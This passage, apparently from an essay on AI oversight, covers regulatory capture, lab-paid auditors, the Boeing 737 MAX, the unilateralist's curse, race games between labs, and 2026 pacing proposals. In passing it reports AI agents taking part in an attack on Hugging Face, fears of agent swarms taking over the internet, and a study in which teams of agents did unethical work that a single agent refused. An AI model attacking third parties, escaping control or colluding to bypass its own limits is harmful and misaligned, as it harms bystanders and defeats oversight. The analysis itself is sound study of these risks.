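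The administration has since relied more on companies to check themselves. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page accord on safety policies, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order, and Trump called the approach "self-policing". CAISI, since renamed, still lacks a permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

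CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that on 3 December the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor.

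## How do overseers come to serve the interests they oversee?

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has an obvious conflict of interest, but an overseer that takes no money from a company can also come to serve its interests.

### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

*The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) gives the classic explanation of how governments come to favour the industries they regulate. It argues that an industry often gets the rules it wants because a few firms gain a lot while the losses are spread across many people. One of its examples is quotas on imported oil, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Divided among about 200 million people, that was about $25 each, too little to make it worth finding out how the quotas worked. The oil companies gained enough to make lobbying worthwhile, so a politician who opposed them would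 face determined opposition and win few votes in return.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, and in states where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, because trucks competed poorly on those routes. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler had less success explaining when states began to license occupations, and more than half of those estimates were not statistically significant. An essay in ProMarket argues that he overclaimed when he wrote that industry acquires regulation "as a rule".

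The possible victims of a dangerous AI model are even more scattered than buyers of petrol. A lab that releases a model early benefits immediately, while each member of the public bears a small and uncertain share of the risk. However, Stigler expected industries to seek rules that keep out new rivals, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely done so in recent decades. The paper predicts that many other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, universities and media companies, would put pressure on a central AI regulator. Such a regulator could be too strict about useful products and still too lenient about dangerous ones.

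### When an agency hides what it knows

Even if the rules are sound, officials may keep quiet about what they find. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models this with a company, an agency that inspects it and a Congress that relies on the agency's reports. The agency sometimes finds hard evidence, which it cannot forge but can hide by claiming to have found nothing. In the model, the evidence is about the company's costs, and Congress could use it to pay the company less. The same reasoning applies if the evidence is a test result showing that an AI model is dangerous.

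The company can offer officials favours to stay silent, but favours are inefficient. A bribe risks prosecution, for example, and an expensive dinner may be worth less to the official than it costs the company. The agency will hide the evidence if

*G*/*c* > *R*

where *G* is the company's gain from concealment, *c* is what it costs the company to provide a favour that officials value at $1, and *R* is the officials' reward for reporting.

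Say the engineer's lab would gain $60 million by releasing its model on time, and each $1 of favours costs it $3. The most it can offer is then worth $20 million to the officials. If reporting the pathogen result would bring them promotions and a bigger budget worth $15 million, they do better by hiding it. Any of three changes would reverse their choice:

| Situation | Lab's gain from concealment | Lab's cost per $1 of favours | Largest favour, as officials value it | Reward for reporting | Outcome |
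|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60m | $3 | $20m | $15m | Agency hides the result |
| Bigger reward | $60m | $3 | $20m | $25m | Agency reports it |
| Costlier favours | $60m | $5 | $12m | $15m | Agency reports it |
| Smaller stakes | $30m | $3 | $10m | $15m | Agency reports it |

Laffont and Tirole found that Congress should reward the agency for reporting and also reduce what the company can gain from the agency's silence, even though this reduction makes the company less efficient. An AI regulator could reduce the lab's gain by answering a bad result with a limited release instead of a ban, so that the lab has less reason to hide the result. But this doesn't help with a model too dangerous for anyone to use, and that is when the lab has the most to gain from silence.

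Adding a second pressure group can make regulation worse, even when it opposes the first. In the model, the company wants the agency to hide evidence that the company's costs are low. Environmentalists want the agency to hide evidence that those costs are high, because an uninformed Congress then settles for less output and so less pollution. Regulation is worse with both groups than with one because Congress has to guard against both.

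Many of the favours an industry can offer its regulators are legal. Laffont and Tirole mention friendships, the hope of a future job and an industry's willingness not to criticise an agency in public. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (2023), De Chiara and Schwarz explain why a company may prefer job offers to bribes. Officials can see that the company hires lenient regulators, so they have reason to trust it to reward them too. De Chiara and Schwarz find that banning all such jobs is usually less efficient than making permission depend on what the official reported.

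### Dependence without favours

An agency can serve a company's interests without receiving any favour from it. In Agrell and Gautier's *A Theory of Soft Capture* (2017), a regulator must spend money to investigate a company, but the company offers less accurate information free of charge. The regulator saves money by passing on this information, and the company profits from whatever stays hidden. Neither has promised the other anything, so an investigator looking for bribes or job offers would find none.

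The engineer's lab could easily end up in this position. An agency without enough testers would ask the lab for its results and receive the memo about "a few anomalous runs", which officials might pass on in good faith.

AI overseers depend on the labs for more than information. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners control nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go to work in the private sector. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, so it needs the labs' goodwill. METR receives early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and computing credits from labs it works with. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance also turn for expertise to the dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. Companies that run shared infrastructure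 for AI agents could make the agents' overseers dependent on them in the same way.

Ending these ties would make evaluators more independent but less well informed, because without access to unreleased models they could not warn anyone about them.

### What experts saw in 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 expert interviews, held in January and February 2024, about whether AI companies were capturing policy in the United States. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups or funders, including four in Europe. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

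| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by presenting regulation as a threat in a race with China | 15 |
| Lobbying and other direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research, often through funding | 10 |
| Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

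Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy. They worried mainly about weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using the rules against competitors. Some thought voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shaped what lawmakers would later consider adequate.

The counts show which channels experts thought important, but not how far any channel changed a law. The list of channels may have prompted some answers, and company staff might have described the same lobbying as useful expertise. Wei and colleagues regard influence as capture only when it produces a policy against the public interest, and that is hard to establish while people disagree about what the policy should be. Two years later, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, describing AI companies' influence as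 a growing threat to the rule of law.

### Auditors under soft pressure

By autumn 2026, governments and labs were both looking to outside evaluators to check the most capable models. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) notes that these evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess. It also reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, so that the labs will want to keep working with them.

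Saurous had little reason to exaggerate, because the remark reflects badly on METR's own independence. The remark does not show that METR has softened a finding. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's February risk report and still saw unpublished evidence for its October review. A smaller evaluator with only one or two clients might be less willing to risk criticising one publicly, and a lab that wants an easy audit can hire someone else.

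An auditor under pressure rarely needs to lie, because the evidence is often ambiguous. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative beyond the settings tested. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about the same result, and a lab could keep hiring the more optimistic one.

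Auditors also need a lab's employees to tell them where to look. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed their account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Even if OpenAI's reason was sound, the dismissals could discourage staff from talking to auditors unless the company makes clear what they may share.

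### A pledge drafted by one of its signatories

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the September accord, which gave outside auditors a formal role. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Politico confirmed Zuckerberg's role with five people familiar with the meeting, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Two of them said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

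The accord creates no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. According to Stan, it also sets no penalties or timeline.

Zuckerberg's authorship does not by itself make the accord a case of capture. The companies promised some checks that no federal law required, so the accord may add a little oversight. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reports that he called it "a start" and that the text acknowledges that government regulation may be needed later. The accord would be capture if officials accepted it in place of stronger rules that the public needed. There is some reason to suspect this. Constantin's *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026) reported earlier in September that Zuckerberg had telephoned Trump about a proposed AI regulator, and that industry would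 run either version under consideration. But the administration already disliked regulation, so it might have chosen a voluntary scheme without his help.

### Boeing's in-house certifiers

US regulators let aircraft manufacturers certify much of their own work, and official inquiries have documented how this went wrong with Boeing's 737 MAX. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, described aviation differently when he compared the accord unfavourably with it: "We do not let airlines certify their own planes" (Khanna, 2026).

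Two of these aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, while Boeing pays their salaries and manages their careers. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries reported in October 2019 that an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw this arrangement, which involved about 1,500 Boeing employees. The panel also found that the FAA did not fully understand MCAS, partly because Boeing had given information about it in fragments to separate groups of officials.

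The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, described several occasions on which Boeing's authorised representatives had failed to alert the FAA to safety problems. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic, but the company did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure. The report also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging.

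In the terms of Laffont and Tirole's model, a representative who reported a problem could expect little reward and perhaps a penalty. The FAA's reliance on Boeing for information was closer to soft capture, because delegation also saved the agency a lot of work. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary judged the delegation system effective, and US airlines had a very good safety record under it.

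The inquiries show that the FAA needed enough expertise of its own to recognise which decisions it should take back from Boeing, not that regulators should never delegate. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve individual representatives and forbade Boeing's managers to interfere with their work. An AI auditor inside a lab would need similar protection.

### Pressure from political leaders

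A government office that no lab can influence may still take orders from a president. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the limits in the company's contract, worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would not allow its model Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth said he would designate it a supply-chain risk, using a power intended to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

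The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces operate, and that a supplier with a veto over military uses could endanger an operation. It also said it had no intention of conducting illegal surveillance. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own, and that surveillance law did not yet account for AI's ability to assemble a detailed picture of a person's life from scattered data.

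The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from another company, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. The argument is a much weaker reason for the designation, which also threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law while it considered the case.

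If Lin was right about the motive, officials used a security power to serve their leaders' interests rather than security. The dispute also made later decisions harder to trust. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick ordered the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June without giving reasons, outsiders could not tell whether the dispute had influenced him. A safety agency under the same leaders might find it hard to block a model that the Pentagon wanted, or to clear one from a company those leaders disliked.

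### Remedies and their limits

An obvious safeguard against the capture of one overseer is to have several. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA staff estimated that the design, if left uncorrected, could cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a repair. When a second aircraft crashed months later, foreign regulators did not wait for the FAA again. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day and the European Union a day later, and the FAA followed on 13 March. However, these regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's work when they first approved the aircraft, so their approvals added little protection. Several AI overseers would offer similarly little protection if they all relied on the same lab's report.

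State officials could assign auditors to AI labs to prevent labs from shopping for lenient ones. The expert panel convened by California's governor recommended considering this, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) studied 473 of these factories. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but 59% did. The researchers randomly selected about half the factories for a new arrangement, in which auditors were randomly assigned, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

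The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much assigning auditors achieved on its own. Checking an AI audit is also harder than remeasuring the smoke from a chimney. And if a lab has captured the office that assigns auditors, that office can choose a lenient one.

California's panel also proposed licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those who lack independence or expertise. Auditors who could lose their licence would have a reason to resist pressure from clients. But only a handful of groups can evaluate frontier models, so a regulator might hesitate to disqualify one. A governor who disliked an auditor's findings could also misuse the power to revoke its licence, so auditors would need a right of appeal.

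A more basic weakness of voluntary audits is that the lab can stop commissioning them. Illinois addressed this with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Labs covered by the law cannot opt out of audits, but they have more reason to look for a lenient auditor. Annual audits will also miss some problems that arise and cause harm between visits.

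Secure funding protects an overseer from retaliation. Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about what people may post. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) recommend that AI companies set up bodies with irrevocable funding, whose members serve fixed terms and can be removed only for good cause. They note that the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, by comparison, serve one-year terms, and that shareholders keep powers to override them. Funding and tenure would not give overseers access to a model, and tenure would also make incompetent members hard to remove.

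They also want some decisions to bind the company and all decisions to be public. Binding decisions prevent a company from ignoring unwelcome findings, and publication makes it harder for an overseer to be quietly lenient. A companion paper by Laffont and Tirole examines how public hearings let outside watchdogs challenge a regulator that sides with industry. In AI, those watchdogs may have to work from redacted reports, because some evidence would help an attacker or a competitor.

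Meta's Oversight Board has made more than 200 binding decisions on whether Meta must keep or remove material. Meta has also adopted about 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations at least in part, by the Board's count. But the binding decisions concern individual posts, which Meta can restore or remove at little cost. The Board can only advise on wider policy. In January 2025, Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. The Board later criticised the changes as hasty but could not reverse them. A similar body at a frontier lab would need binding authority over releases, where obeying it could cost the company billions of dollars.

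## What goes wrong when each developer decides for itself?

A board that could block any release at the engineer's lab would have no power over the lab's rivals. Suppose four rivals have similar models, and all five labs care only about the public good. Each lab tests its model carefully and then decides for itself whether to release it. A harmful release is still much more likely than if one lab decided for all five.

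### One optimist is enough

Say that releasing such a model would do one unit of harm, and that each lab estimates the value of a release with a random error whose standard deviation is also one unit. A lab releases if its estimate is above zero. In the model of the unilateralist's curse by Bostrom and colleagues, the chance that at least one of *N* labs releases is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

where *p* is the chance that any one lab mistakes the harmful release for a good one. If the errors follow a bell curve, *p* is 16%. The chance that somebody releases rises to 58% with five labs and 82% with ten, though no lab has become less careful or more selfish.

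The formula assumes that the labs' errors are independent. Real labs use many of the same benchmarks and outside testers, so they will often be wrong together. That lowers the chance of at least one harmful release:

| Number of labs | Independent errors | Half the variance shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they are a poor safeguard. If every lab relies on the same faulty test and it wrongly indicates that a model is safe, they all release the model, and none has a contrary result to warn the others with.

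Sharing evidence helps much more when the labs' errors differ. If five labs with independent errors took a majority vote, they would approve the harmful release only 3% of the time. Averaging their estimates would lower this to about 1%. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest sharing data and reasoning as a first defence, but they note that sharing can be slow and the data may itself be dangerous. For example, the engineer's lab could not safely circulate the answers that helped a tester with a pathogen.

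A lab can also correct for the curse without talking to other labs. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. By the same logic, a lab should ask what a release is worth if every other lab has decided against it. In one version of the model, where releases are as likely to be good as bad, each of four labs should release only if its estimate is above 1. For the harmful release in the example, this cuts the chance that any lab goes ahead from 50% to 9%, while a release that would do one unit of good still goes ahead 94% of the time.

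The remaining remedy is for each lab to keep its own opinion but let the group decide, by obeying the law or holding a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could determine whether it was safe. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. National law is a weaker remedy for a technology that several countries can build, because the most optimistic country may allow what the others forbid.

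Bostrom and colleagues also see a problem with letting only those able to act vote. People who judged the project a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out. This is a serious objection to letting frontier labs decide among themselves, because people who think the technology is too dangerous to build usually don't found labs.

Some critics think unilateral action deserves more credit. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their argument. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would probably have objected. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have offset the curse in the past. Ellsberg's case better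 supports letting any employee warn the public than letting any lab release a model, because other people can still correct a decision after a leak but lose that chance once a model's weights are openly released.

The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one lab can veto a joint plan, such as an agreement to slow down. If the plan would do one unit of good but needs all five labs to agree, at least one will wrongly refuse 58% of the time.

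### A race without a mistake

The curse arises only when somebody misjudges the risk, but labs can race towards a danger even when they all judge it correctly. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example of two countries that could each rush to build an AI far more capable than people. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% or 60%, depending on which country builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes.

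The example also works for two labs that agree the risk is 50% whichever of them rushes. Suppose each lab values survival at 100 if it wins the race, 50 if its rival wins, and 75 if neither rushes, and values extinction at 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows one lab's expected score, with a second column for a less dangerous technology.

| What the labs do | Score if rushing carries a 50% risk | Score if rushing carries a 30% risk |
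|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Only this lab rushes | 50 | 70 |
| Only the rival rushes | 25 | 35 |
| Both rush | 37.5 | 52.5 |

At a 50% risk, each lab does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If both labs go slowly, neither gains by rushing, but a lab that expects its rival to rush does better by rushing too. Carlsmith stresses that such expectations can be self-fulfilling.

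At a 30% risk, a lab does better by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and end up with 52.5 instead of the 67.5 they would get if neither rushed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance cannot solve it, so the labs would need an outside authority or an agreement with penalties. The lower risk makes the race harder to stop in this example, because a lab now gains by rushing even if its rival does not.

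Carlsmith adds that a participant who does not believe in the danger may rush regardless. A lab that wants to be careful can still use its lead over such a rival to work on safety, but only for as long as the lead lasts.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic originally promised to pause if safeguards fell behind, regardless of what its rivals did. Semafor reported that the company replaced this promise in February 2026 with more flexible responses. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member argued against the company binding itself in advance.

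In the example, a lab whose rival is sure to rush scores 37.5 by rushing and 25 by waiting, so Anthropic's reasoning is sound if its rivals' plans did not depend on its own. But if the labs were in a stag hunt, Anthropic's promise was one of the few reasons for the others to think that waiting was safe, and withdrawing it gave them a reason to hurry. Anthropic could have promised to pause if named rivals did the same. That would not have put it at a disadvantage while they raced, and would still have given them some reassurance.

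In January, a month before the change, the blogger thezvi criticised this line of thought in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in an essay that others would go ahead regardless, and thezvi took this as a commitment to racing that ruled out doing much about it. In the company's defence, a promise it no longer expected to keep would have misled anyone who relied on it.

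### The call to slow down together

By September, Amodei wanted the labs to slow down together, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement). He was also alarmed by July's attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

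Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that labs admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed to this on its own. He also proposed that labs in democratic countries agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that those countries' governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states.

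Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea and promised embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX's AI business, also endorsed the call, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the labs before release.

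According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was also supportive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

The leaders' statements suggest that several labs might go slowly if the others did, as in a stag hunt. But a lab that planned to rush would also have reason to say this. Evaluators embedded in the labs could help distinguish sincere statements from insincere ones if they had enough access. thezvi later complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs were withholding some of the access they had promised evaluators, partly to protect trade secrets.

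Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that unrestrained competition was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. A slowdown that keeps every lab in its current position benefits the leader most. Amodei may still be right about the danger, but his company's lead is a good reason for someone else to set the pace.

### Can liability and competition do the job?

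Mark Zuckerberg answered on 15 September that each lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. According to Chris Thomas of Reuters, his two main reasons were that labs faced "significant" liability for harm and that customers would choose models they could trust, so any lab that neglected alignment would fall behind. Zuckerberg's example was Muse, an AI agent that Meta had held back for several months to make it safer. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

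The Muse delay and OpenAI's decision later that month to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra are both evidence that a lab can be careful without an agreement. In both cases, though, the faults would have affected the company's own users, who could switch to a competitor. Competition gives a lab much less reason to protect third parties, as Hugging Face was when agents attacked it.

Liability covers harm to strangers, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion plans a release with a 1% chance of doing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the lab would expect to pay at most $1 billion. It would lose money by spending $5 billion to remove the risk, even though the public would gain four times that amount. Courts also take time. Facebook and Instagram had been in use for many years when Meta agreed, weeks before Zuckerberg's post, to pay up to $18 billion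 to settle claims that it designed them to addict children. Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and thezvi, who is often critical of him, agrees that liability alone is not enough. Zuckerberg's argument is strongest for ordinary product faults, where the damage is easy to trace and small enough to pay for, and weakest for the catastrophes that prompted the call to slow down.

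### What Anthropic did on its own

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had, on its own, moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if its safety work had not progressed enough. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that the company was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its systems. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so the delay will set Anthropic's progress back by somewhat less than six weeks.

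Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a three-month delay would have a year earlier. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors clearly did not treat the delay as a disaster. February's argument that slowing down alone would do a lab too much harm therefore looks too strong, at least for a short delay by a company near the front.

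Anthropic was more cautious about a second commitment. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, though Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If a lab produced a new model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would leave 76 days to use each model to help build its successor. A 60-day wait would leave 30 days, and a 90-day wait would leave none. The gap between 14 and 60 days roughly shows how much more slowly Anthropic thinks labs should go than it is willing to go alone.

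In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes that rivals will copy such steps in what he calls a "race to the top". He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies, he says, often then became interested in the same practices. This could plausibly spread practices that are easy to adopt and visible to recruits. It is less likely to spread long delays, because a rival that delayed would lose its position. Amodei also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He now wants a law to make limits on pace compulsory.

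### The antitrust objection

Labs that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said on 15 September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

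Several people doubted that the labs needed an antitrust exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google without one. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. It also cites a 2014 government statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to cause antitrust problems.

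But the 2014 statement does not settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction of output, and existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. So labs can probably warn one another about a dangerous flaw, but agreeing to a three-month delay carries a much larger legal risk.

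Developers that agreed to slow down together might face a lawsuit even if the government approved. On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) that a new suit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. The accusation does not prove that the companies agreed to anything, but it gives cautious company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the pace of development. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether a joint slowdown counted as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

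Ferguson's suspicion is a strong argument against a broad exemption. A few leading companies could use one to protect their position, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a delay was for safety or for commercial reasons. The suspicion is a weaker argument against a speed limit set by law, because each lab would be obeying the government and would need no agreement with its rivals. The law could still burden newcomers, though less if it applied only to the most capable models.

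### Merging the labs into one project

A more drastic way to end the race is to merge the competitors into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers this for Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It concludes, with great uncertainty, that a merger would probably do more harm than good.

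A single merged project would have no Western rivals to race, though its own teams might compete. It would also end any race to the top, in which labs examine one another's models and try to look more responsible. Its effect on a race with China is uncertain. Pooled computing power might give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause, but China might pool its own in response. Leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

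It is also unclear whether merging labs into one project would improve security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would attract more determined attacks. If it were very large, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small projects. The case for merging is stronger if security depends on the weakest lab, since a thief who needs only one dangerous model can steal it from there.

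Forethought worries most about concentration of power. Rival labs have the expertise to notice one another's misconduct and a motive to expose it, and they compete to sell advanced AI to everyone else. A single project close to the government would face neither scrutiny from rivals nor competition for customers, which would make it easier for a small group to use the technology to seize control. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company could refuse some military uses and the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. With only one project, either the government would have no alternative supplier or the developer would have little power to refuse.

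The strongest objection is that Forethought may underrate the danger of losing control of AI. It puts the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10% and acknowledges that it has not modelled the trade-off. If each separate project is another chance to build an uncontrollable system, and one such system is enough to cause a catastrophe, someone who thinks such a catastrophe is likely could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for fewer projects.

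Merging five labs would also end the unilateralist's curse among them, but how much this helps depends on how the merged project makes decisions. If its director relies on one estimate, the chance of the harmful release in the earlier example falls from 58% to 16%. Combining five independent estimates would cut it to about 1%, but teams that share tests and a boss will struggle to produce independent estimates.

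Forethought also assumed that governments could fairly easily regulate a race between separate companies. That looked doubtful by December 2026, when the federal government was relying mainly on a voluntary accord. However, the same government would probably oversee a merged project, and if it cannot restrain five companies, it may do no better with a single, more powerful project.

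## Why can a team of AI agents act less safely than its members?

Like rival companies, AI agents can each behave well and still produce a danger together. Even copies of one model, working on the same job for the same employer, sometimes do things as a team that the model refuses to do alone. Suppose the engineer's lab asks a team of agents to investigate her pathogen result. One reruns the test, another checks the scoring and a third writes the summary. Each may do its part well without any of them assessing whether the model is safe to release.

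### The loan plan that a single agent refused to write

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks that set profit against ethics. Ten were consulting jobs, each modelled on conduct that got a real company into trouble with a US federal agency, and two were programming jobs. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, mainly tested its model Claude Opus 4.1. They scored the ethics of its consulting proposals against the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its models.

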